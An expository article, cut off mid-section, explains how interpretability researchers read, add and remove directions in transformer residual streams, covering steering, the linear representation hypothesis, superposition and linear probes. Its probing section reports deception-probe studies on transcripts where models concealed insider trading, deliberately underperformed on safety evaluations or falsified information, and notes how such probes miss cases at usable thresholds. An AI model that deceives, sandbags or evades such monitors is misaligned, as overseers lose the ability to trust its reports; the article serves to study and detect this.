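# Reading, Adding and Removing Directions in the Residual Stream of Language Models

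## The residual stream and the operations performed on it

The residual stream is a vector, or list of numbers, that holds a transformer language model's working state at each position in a text. Every layer of the model takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it. Many methods for studying the inner workings of language models measure or change this vector. A linear probe measures it along a direction to tell, for example, whether the text is in French. Activation steering adds a direction while the model runs to change what it writes, and concept erasure removes one. Function vectors and several methods of editing a model's weights use much the same arithmetic. All of these methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions.

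### From text to token scores

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary token, supplies a starting vector for each token in the text. This vector has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and can have tens of thousands in large models. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position, while newer models such as Llama usually add position information inside the attention blocks. The result is the first state of the residual stream, with one vector per token position.

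The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the layer as two additions. With the normalisation steps that they leave out put back in, it reads:

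h_mid = h + Attention(norm(h))

h_next = h_mid + MLP(norm(h_mid))

The norm step rescales the vector to a standard size before the block uses it. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. A common simplification skips the subtraction.

An attention block moves information between positions using several heads that run in parallel. At a given position, a head compares a "query" computed from the current vector with "keys" computed from the vectors at that position and each earlier one, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the "values", computed from the same positions. It then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at the current position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework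 for Transformer Circuits* that the weights determine only which positions a head draws on, while separate matrices determine what it takes from them and how that enters the stream.

The MLP block processes each position separately. It contains a few thousand neurons, 3,072 per layer in the smallest GPT-2. Each neuron takes the dot product of the normalised stream and a fixed vector of input weights, then applies a nonlinear function to get its activation. The activation scales the neuron's fixed output vector, and the block sums these scaled vectors.

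After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

"Reading" from the stream is standard shorthand for multiplying it by fixed weights, and "writing" to it for adding a vector to it.

### The stream as a sum

The name comes from the additions. As *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains it, a layer adds to its input where it might have replaced it. After L layers, therefore, the stream at one position is

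h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

where e is the starting embedding and aᵢ and mᵢ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer i. Normalisation does not spoil the sum, since in this design it acts only on the copy that a block takes in. The stream itself does no processing; Elhage and colleagues call it a communication channel.

One can cut the sum finer. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, split it into single neurons, single dimensions of the attention output, embeddings and bias terms. Each contributes a number c times a fixed vector u, so that h = Σ c·u. A later neuron with input weights k then receives, apart from a constant,

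(1/Z) Σ c (k·u)

where Z is the divisor from normalisation and k·u measures how well the earlier component's output vector lines up with k. Most of these alignments turn out to be close to zero. In GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5, a small subset of the earlier components was enough to keep a neuron's activation close to its original value after Knittel and Pfister had replaced all the others with their averages.

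Adding and subtracting vectors is therefore a natural way to intervene on a transformer. An experimenter who adds a vector v to the stream adds one more term to a sum that already has thousands. A later neuron receives k·h + k·v before normalisation, just as it would if an earlier layer had written v. According to Elhage and colleagues, anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. They found some neurons whose output vectors point almost opposite to their input weights, which hints that these neurons perform such deletions.

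Deletion may be useful because the components of a trained model must share the stream's dimensions, so the vectors they write overlap. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Transformers that theorists construct by hand can avoid this overlap by having each layer write only to entries that are still zero.

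An individual entry of the residual stream vector need not represent anything in particular. Elhage and colleagues noted that one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The methods therefore work with directions rather than single entries.

Treating the stream as a plain sum has limits. Adding a vector changes Z, which rescales everything else in the stream that later blocks receive. Some recent designs also replace the single stream with several parallel ones. The model in *mHC* (2025), from DeepSeek-AI, mixes its streams from layer to layer with learned matrices, so its state is no longer a simple running total. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), which analyzes such a model, reports that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not carry over directly.

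### Reading, adding, removing and swapping

The inner product of two vectors, a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The length of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself, and a unit vector has length 1. Dividing a vector by its length gives a unit vector in the same direction. Two vectors are perpendicular when their inner product is zero. The projection of h onto a unit vector v is (v·h)v, the part of h that lies along v.

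Write h for the activation, meaning the value of the residual stream on a given input, and let v be a unit vector. The four basic operations are:

- Read: v·h
- Add: h + αv, where the number α is the strength
- Remove: h − (v·h)v
- Swap: h − (v·h)v + βw, where w is the direction to put in and β its amount

A three-dimensional example illustrates these operations. Let h = (2, 1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The reading of h along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.

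Removing v means subtracting 2v = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from h. This leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2), whose reading along v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The third entry is unchanged because the third entry of v is 0. Removing v again would change nothing, because the reading is already 0.

To add v at strength 3, add (1.8, 2.4, 0). The result is (3.8, 3.4, 2), and its reading along v is 5. The reading has increased by 3, which equals the strength, as it always does when v has unit length.

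A swap removes the component of h along v and adds the same amount of a second unit vector, here w = (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is perpendicular to v. The component along v is 2, so the result is (0.8, −0.6, 2) + 2w = (2.4, −1.8, 2). This vector has a component of 0 along v and 3 along w, because h already had a component of 1 along w and the swap added 2.

Subtracting (v·h)v removes the component along v only if v has unit length. If someone forgets to rescale and uses (3, 4, 0), which has the same direction as v but length 5, the reading becomes 10 and the subtraction gives (2, 1, 2) − 10 × (3, 4, 0) = (−28, −39, 2). This result has a large component in the opposite direction, when it should have none. For a vector of any length, the correct formula divides by the squared length: h − (v·h)v/(v·v).

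The literature defines swapping in more than one way. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) finds how much of v and how much of w the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves the rest alone. In the example, h contains 2 of v and 1 of w, so the exchange yields 1 of v and 2 of w, or (2.2, −0.4, 2). When v and w are not perpendicular, reading each direction separately counts their overlap twice, so the method uses a pseudoinverse to solve for both amounts together. In that case, the cruder method of removing v and then adding w is also flawed, because adding w brings back some of v.

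*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept switch" for a different operation, h − 2(v·h)v. It reflects the activation, so a reading of 2 becomes −2 and the activation in the example becomes (−0.4, −2.2, 2). The reflection uses no second direction and replaces a concept with its opposite, which suits a two-way contrast such as positive and negative sentiment. It has no obvious use for an exchange like the one Anthropic's researchers made, of soccer for rugby.

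### One form for every edit

Every edit in the last few paragraphs that works with fixed directions v and w, the exchange of perpendicular directions included, has the form

h → h + g(h)u

Here u is the fixed vector to write, and g(h) is a number that sets how strongly to write it. Reading supplies g(h) and does not itself change the residual stream.

| Edit | g(h): how strongly to write | u: what to write |
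|---|---|---|
| Steering | α, the same for every input | v |
| Removal | −(v·h) | v |
| Reflection | −2(v·h) | v |
| Swap in equal amount | v·h | w − v |
| Exchange (v and w perpendicular) | v·h − w·h | w − v |
| MLP neuron | the neuron's activation | the neuron's output vector |

The g column shows how steering and removal differ in practice. Steering makes the same change however much of the concept the text already contains. The size of the change made by removal depends on the reading, so removal does nothing where the reading is zero.

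The last row of the table describes a part of the model, while the other rows describe things an experimenter does. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) wrote the output of the whole MLP block as a sum of such terms, each a fixed vector multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. Newer models often compute the coefficient with an extra gate, but it is still one number per neuron. A neuron with input weights v and output vector −v can carry out the removal from the worked example if its nonlinear function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Ignoring normalisation, its activation on h = (2, 1, 2) is 2, so it adds −2v to the residual stream, which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). The neurons that Elhage and colleagues suspected of deleting information have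 roughly this structure.

Trained interventions such as representation fine-tuning also fit this framework. Representation fine-tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a small edit to its activations. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives two variants, which for a single direction are h + (p·h + b)u and h + (p·h + b − u·h)u, where p, b and u are learned and u has unit length in the second. The −u·h term removes whatever the activation already had along u, so the new reading along u is exactly p·h + b. In practice these methods use several directions at once, and the edit is a sum with one term per direction.

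An edit can also change the weights. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds λuk^T to a weight matrix, where u is a column vector, k^T is a row vector and λ is the strength of the edit. For any input x, this shifts the matrix's output by λ(k·x)u. If that output goes into the stream, the stream shifts by the same amount. This edit differs from those in the table only in that g depends on x, the matrix's input, which need not be the stream itself.

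### Where the operations come from

Researchers did arithmetic on word vectors before the transformer existed. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the word vectors learned by a neural language model and found that many relations between words corresponded to roughly constant offsets between their vectors. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", was very close to the vector for "queen". This method answered almost 40% of their grammatical analogy questions correctly. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues used the same method. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", they computed biggest − big + small and took the word whose vector was closest in angle to the result. Their skip-gram model, which learns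 word vectors by predicting each word's neighbours, correctly answered 55% of questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar.

The search excludes the three words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, included them and found that the nearest word was the starting word, "small" in this example, 93% of the time. For plurals, ignoring the offset and returning the starting word's nearest neighbour was right in 70% of cases, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right in 45%. The offsets still carried information, since the full method beat the nearest-neighbour baseline by 33 to 42 percentage points averaged over all categories, depending on the set of word vectors. But they were much less precise than the famous example suggests, and usually too short to leave the starting word's neighbourhood.

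Steering a language model differs from this in two ways. The experimenter chooses the strength and can increase it as far as necessary, and judges the result by what the remaining layers do with the altered vector. Elhage and colleagues' description of the residual stream makes such an experiment easy to reason about, although they developed it on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks.

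In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tested an early version of adding vectors to hidden states, using the smallest GPT-2. They froze the model and, for each target sentence, used gradient descent to find one vector that would make the model produce that sentence when added to its hidden states. In the middle layers this worked almost perfectly, scoring 99 to 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the target text on a scale of 0 to 100. They also averaged the vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews. Adding the difference between the two averages to a review's vector could reverse the review's sentiment. With twice the difference, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is unpleasant." With one and a half times the difference, the model repeated itself.

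The score depended heavily on where the vector was added, falling to 34 at the embedding layer and to 7 just before the unembedding. Subramani and colleagues found the second failure somewhat surprising and suggested that the model has very little capacity left above that point. The algebra supports this explanation. Only a matrix multiplication remains, so a fixed vector adds the same set of offsets to the token logits at every step, which cannot produce a sentence whose next word keeps changing.

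## What it means for a concept to be a direction

Reading, adding or removing a concept's direction assumes that the concept has one. Researchers usually expect this because of the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known form comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which researchers at Anthropic proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 2 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. These papers use the name for different versions of the hypothesis, and a result can refute one version without refuting another.

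### Versions of the hypothesis

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished the weak claim that networks represent some features as directions from the strong claim that they represent all features this way. Smith thought the weak claim had considerable evidence behind it but the strong claim was speculative. A single feature that a model uses but no direction captures would refute the strong claim but not the weak one, which is only about some features. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which counts against the strong claim if it requires every feature to be one-dimensional, as Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

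Smith's objection to the strong version is that a model may know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program probably represents the board internally, but it need not represent the rule for moving knights, since a collection of circuits could simply produce legal knight moves. If applying a rule always meant looking it up, the program would need another rule for applying what it had found, and so on without end. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong". This is a good argument against the hope that a complete list of directions would describe everything a model does, but it is weaker against the hypothesis itself, since one can deny that an unrepresented rule is a "feature".

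Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models*, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original definition had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they are mathematically linear. Olah cares mainly about linearity, which has two parts. The first, composition as addition, means that a model represents several features at once by adding their vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, means that a longer vector in the same direction represents more of the same feature. A circle representing the days of the week can satisfy both, because the model can add a point on the circle to other features and can lengthen or shorten that point's vector.

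Adding concept vectors can also lose information about which properties belong to which object. If a model had one fixed vector each for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", the sum for a red square and a blue circle would equal the sum for a blue square and a red circle. A model that tells the two scenes apart from a single activation must therefore do more than add these vectors. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) ask more generally whether representations have structure beyond a "bag of features".

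*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies three more meanings in the literature, which it calls subspace, measurement and intervention. The table compares all seven.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every feature is a direction | One feature that is not |
| Weak | Some features are directions | No single finding |
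| Subspace | Pairs such as king/queen and man/woman differ by parallel vectors | Differences that point in unrelated directions |
| Measurement | A linear probe gives the probability of the concept | Linear probes that fail on information the activation contains |
| Intervention | Adding a vector changes the concept and no other | No change, or changes to unrelated concepts |
| Composition as addition | The vector for two features together is the sum of their vectors | A combination that no such sum reproduces |
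| Intensity as scaling | A longer vector means more of the feature | A longer vector that means something else, as in some small recurrent networks |

Users of steering vectors often also want a direction to stay the same across contexts and even languages, and they want to change one feature without changing others (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). In practice, directions vary and overlap, but Braun thinks partial success is often enough for steering.

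### Why a model might use directions

The blocks of a transformer read the residual stream through linear maps, so a neuron can pick up a feature stored along a direction in a single step. A feature stored in another form takes extra computation to decode. A model could still store features in other forms, because MLP blocks are nonlinear and a large model has dozens of layers in which to decode them.

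The unembedding is linear too, and here the argument is exact. Let λ be the final normalised state of the stream and γ(y) the unembedding vector of token y. The softmax makes the probability of y proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so the denominator cancels when one token's probability is divided by another's:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

Whatever the earlier layers compute, they can affect the choice between these two words only by changing the reading along one fixed direction. Only experiments can show whether "woman" and "man", or the French "reine" and "roi", share that direction, because the algebra does not guarantee it.

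Training may also favour linearity. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, analysed a simplified mathematical model of how concepts give rise to text. In this model, next-token prediction and the implicit bias of gradient descent together promote linear representations. Implicit bias is the tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Braun suggests that normalisation also contributes, since it favours a code that still works after rescaling.

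The training data also matter. Merullo and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lee and colleagues, looked for linear maps from a model's state at a subject, such as a country, to its state for the related object, such as the capital. They found them for relations whose pairs often occur together in the training data, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their CEOs. If the architecture alone produced linearity, frequency should make no difference. These arguments therefore give reason to expect many linear features, but not to expect that all features are linear.

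### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues tried to connect their three versions mathematically. They treat a concept as something that can vary on its own, and call two concepts causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Gender and English versus French are causally separable because each combination has its own word: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English versus French and English versus Russian are not, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once.

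Suppose the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on are all positive multiples of one vector γ_W. Then, by the equation above, the log-odds of the female word are a positive multiple of λ·γ_W, so γ_W works as a linear probe. Unlike a trained probe, it cannot pick up accidental correlations, such as the French texts in a dataset being mostly about men.

The steering vector λ_W should change only gender. Adding it to λ shifts the log-odds for gender in proportion to λ_W·γ_W and the log-odds for language in proportion to λ_W·γ_Z, where γ_Z is the probe direction for English versus French. So λ_W must have a positive inner product with γ_W and a zero inner product with γ_Z.

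The probe for a concept may not be the right direction to add, because adding it can also change the reading for another concept. Suppose γ_W = (1, 0) reads female and γ_Z = (1, 1) reads French. Adding (1, 0) to λ raises both readings by 1. The best direction to add is (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from γ_W. It raises the reading for female by 1 and changes the reading for French by 1 − 1 = 0.

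A causal inner product replaces a·b with aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix that makes separable concepts perpendicular. In the example, M can have rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying γ_W by M then gives the steering vector (1, −1), and multiplying γ_Z by M gives (0, 1), which changes language without changing gender. Park and colleagues proved that multiplying a concept's probe by M always gives a steering vector, provided that each concept is separable from enough others for their directions to span the whole space. The probe can be computed from pairs of words. Building M into the coordinates makes the probe and steering vector identical, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from such a shared space.

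Park and colleagues needed a special inner product because training does not supply one. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final state by the inverse transpose of A, changes the angles between concepts but leaves all the model's probabilities the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Probes and steering vectors are both lists of d numbers, but they transform differently under a change of coordinates, so comparing them requires a choice of inner product. The versions of the hypothesis that Yao and colleagues examine can all be stated without an inner product, but much of the evidence for them depends on one because it consists of cosines and lengths.

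Park and colleagues estimated M as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. They assumed that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French does little to help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. In LLaMA-2 they found consistent directions for gender, translation, plurals and countries' capitals, but not for the relation of part to whole. Separable concepts were close to perpendicular under the new inner product.

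Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same perpendicularity almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect it. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and the inverse covariance matrix evens out the remaining differences between directions. This does not affect the theorem, but it removes much of the evidence that the estimated M tracks meaning.

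The theorem also covers only the last layer, where the unembedding is applied to the state. A vector added earlier passes through more nonlinear blocks, and the proof doesn't cover their effect on it. Yet experimenters usually get their best results in the middle of the network. Agarwal and colleagues (2025), for example, studied six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, and found that probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem. They also argue that the three versions can be joined at any layer, since adding αv to an activation raises its inner product with v by α times the squared length of v. But this is true of any vector, even a random one, so it doesn't show that later layers respond to the change.

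### Superposition

The residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 directions in it can be mutually perpendicular. Text involves far more concepts than that. Under superposition, the proposal that gave *Toy Models* its title, a model stores more features than the stream has dimensions by using directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular.

A high-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. For 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is an angle of about 89 degrees. Among a million random directions, the closest pair would have a cosine of only about 0.11.

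The cost is interference. Suppose that the activation is a sum of unit vectors a_j, each multiplied by the strength z_j of its feature. Reading feature i then gives

a_i·h = z_i + Σ z_j (a_i·a_j), summed over the other features j

With 64 other features active at strength 1 and typical cosines of 1/64, positive and negative errors mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about √64/64, or 0.125. If all 64 errors had the same sign, they would add up to 1, as large as the signal.

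How many features fit depends on which of these cases the readings must handle. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) requires accurate readings for every possible set of k active features out of m. Worst-case interference grows in proportion to k, while the cosines between feature directions shrink only as 1/√d, so the number of dimensions d must grow roughly as k². The paper proves that about k² log m dimensions are enough and that no linear method can do much better. With a nonlinear decoder, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough.

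A model could therefore store features as directions that a linear probe cannot read. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, which means storing features as directions, from linear accessibility, which means that a linear probe can read them. Olah had considered adding approximate linear readability to the definition of a linear representation, but was not confident that it belonged there. Garg and colleagues also showed that the vector for reading one feature needs to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors that store the others, but the storage vectors need not be nearly perpendicular to one another.

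Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asked for less. The set of active features is fixed in advance, the directions are random, and the readings need only be accurate with high probability. If noise is left out, it is then enough that

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

where ε is the largest error allowed and δ the probability of exceeding it. For a million features, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, 4,096 dimensions suffice for 26 active features. The construction in Garg and colleagues' proof, with the same numbers, guarantees only 3. Both proofs are conservative, so the true capacities may be higher.

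Vompa's result helps explain how simple probes could work on ordinary inputs despite heavy superposition. But it assumes random directions, and trained models do not place their features at random. Vompa notes that features such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, which makes them easier to read when they occur together. The same overlap could mislead a probe on a text about Christmas in July.

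### Othello-GPT and the choice of feature

Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on the move sequences of Othello games, without being shown the board. In Othello, two players place black and white stones and capture each other's by flipping them to the other colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested whether linear probes could recover the state of the board from the model's residual stream. As Lee and colleagues recount, probes for black and white stones were only 62 to 75% accurate. When they relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy in a middle layer reached 99%. The first probes' low accuracy therefore did not mean that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

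Algebra explains the difference. Let c be +1 for a black stone and −1 for a white one. Let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let r be +1 for a stone that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's stone. Then c = p × r. If the model stores r and p along two directions, a linear probe can read either one, but it can't compute c from them because it can only add readings, not multiply them. Because the players alternate, r alone gives almost no information about colour over a whole game. A probe trained only on positions with black to move would be able to read colour, since c and r are equal in those positions.

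So the same activations can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how the experimenter defines the feature and which positions the dataset includes. Lee and colleagues find the same dependence in older work on word vectors. One set, called GloVe, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and less than 30% in a larger one. Even "gender" refers to different features, since some studies test whether "king" can be changed into "queen" and others test whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman.

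Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. They define a feature as linearly represented if some linear map, plus a constant, predicts it from the activations with an average error on that dataset no greater than a stated tolerance. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that a linear probe at layer 4 of Othello-GPT can tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's with at most 2% error on ordinary games. Testing the separate claim that the model uses this information requires changing the representation and checking that the output changes as it would if the board were different.

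Many papers cite the hypothesis to justify a linear method, but under this proposal a finding about gender in the last layer of LLaMA-2 does not justify a probe for deception in a middle layer of another model. Researchers have to test the hypothesis again for each new model. The definition also leaves them to choose the feature, and they can keep redefining it until a linear probe succeeds. With Othello-GPT, redefining the feature revealed how the model represents the board. In other cases, redefinition could simply prevent the hypothesis from ever being refuted, and researchers cannot distinguish the two from the definition alone.

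## Reading: linear probes and vocabulary lenses

Linear probes use labelled examples to find a concept in activations. Vocabulary lenses need no labels, because they use the model's unembedding to translate an activation into tokens. Newer methods train a second language model to describe an activation, or to write text that activates a given direction.

### How to build a probe

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built probes for deception in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their procedure is fairly typical:

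1. Write contrasting examples. Bajwa and Poesio put each of 306 true facts into two conversations, one with an instruction that calls the assistant honest and one with an instruction that calls it deceptive. Both conversations break off five words before the end of the fact, when the assistant could still finish it truthfully or falsely.
2. Run the model and save the residual stream at the chosen tokens. They used only the tokens of the unfinished fact, since a probe on the instruction could simply detect the word "deceptive".
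3. Fit a direction w that separates the two groups, using 80% of the facts.
4. Choose the layer where such directions best predict examples left out of the fit. Here it was layer 12 of 32.
5. Compute w·h at each token and combine the results into one score. The options were to average them, use the last token alone, or learn which tokens to weight most.
6. Choose a threshold above which the probe flags a text.
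7. Test the probe on new data, preferably data unlike the training examples.

The right threshold depends on how much each kind of error matters. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold for a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks by minimising a weighted average of its error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions.

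Researchers who only want to compare probes often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every positive example above every negative one gets 1.

### Three ways to fit the direction

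Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations of the examples with and without the concept. Let Σ be the within-group covariance matrix, computed from the activations after subtracting each group's average.

| Method | Direction w |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | μ₊ − μ₋ |
| Difference of means corrected by the covariance | Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) |
| Logistic regression | The w that, with a constant b, best predicts the labels |

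Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). Training finds the w and b that minimise the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), usually with a penalty on the length of w to limit overfitting. The corrected difference of means is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s.

The methods can disagree even on simple data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, considered a model that stores truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. For example, suppose the activation is

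h = y(1, 0) + z(1, 1)

where y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and z is +1 or −1 at random. The difference of means is (2, 0), because z averages out. Reading along (1, 0) gives y + z, which is 0 for half of the statements and so says nothing about their truth. Reading along (1, −1) gives exactly y. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to this second direction. So does the covariance correction, if the data also contain a little noise in every direction so that Σ has an inverse.

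On data like the training data, (1, −1) is the better probe. But the model stores truth along (1, 0), and only the plain difference of means finds that direction. If new texts contained another feature, stored along (0, 1), that never varied in training, it would change the reading along (1, −1) but not along (1, 0). Marks and Tegmark therefore recommend the correction only for data drawn from the same distribution as the training set. The correction also requires a good estimate of Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct numbers for a stream with 4,096 entries, while a difference of means needs only two averages.

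Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes generalised about as well as the alternatives in tests on Llama 2 models, and that intervening with their directions had more effect on the models' answers. Bajwa and Poesio compared difference of means with logistic regression for three behaviours. Logistic regression averaged over tokens was the best detector of deception and of high-stakes situations on new data. A difference of means at the last token was the best detector of sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false claim, with an AUROC of 0.879. The replies in the sycophancy dataset followed a template and usually differed only in their final word, so averaging over tokens diluted the signal.

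### What a high score shows

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by memorising it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this in probes that used activations from ELMo, a language model older than GPT-2, to label words by part of speech. As a control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that was the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

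A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but more selective, so accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently.

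The control is imperfect because its random labels depend on which word is present, and activations contain that information. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts scored 74.48% on a similar control task, which would have made it the least selective probe in the study, although another of the study's tests had indicated the opposite. More recently, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tailored its control to a particular shortcut. It trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would rescue a direct answer when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an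 average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B.

A test with random labels does not reveal a confound, which is a second property correlated with the label. Marks and Tegmark used true and false statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]." The probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 assigned to these statements had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth. When "not" was inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detects probable text would therefore seem to detect truth on the first set but would be wrong more often than right on the second. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". Training on both sets together helps, because the probability of a statement then no longer consistently predicts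 its label.

Bajwa and Poesio's deception data have a similar problem. Their paired examples differ only in the instruction, so a probe can get a perfect score by detecting that someone told the assistant to deceive. Three of their five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts. The best score was 0.992 on AI Liar, another dataset in which the context differs but the answers are identical. It was 0.706 on Roleplaying, where the context is the same and the assistant either lies or tells the truth.

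Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, whose training design Bajwa and Poesio reused, got much better results with a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They trained several kinds of deception probe on it and tested them on transcripts in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. Bajwa and Poesio report that the Apollo group's logistic regression probe reached 0.964 on Roleplaying. They attribute the gap mainly to model size but did not test a larger model.

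A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a usable threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of Gemini agents at work, some of which contained falsified information. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% with one that flagged 1%. Even at 1%, there would be 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 neutral turns. The probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records, so it detected falsification in the text rather than an intention inside Gemini.

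None of these scores show that the model uses the information, since a probe can find information that no later layer reads. As with Othello-GPT's board, we have to intervene, for example by erasing the concept, to test whether the model uses it.

### Better features and long prompts

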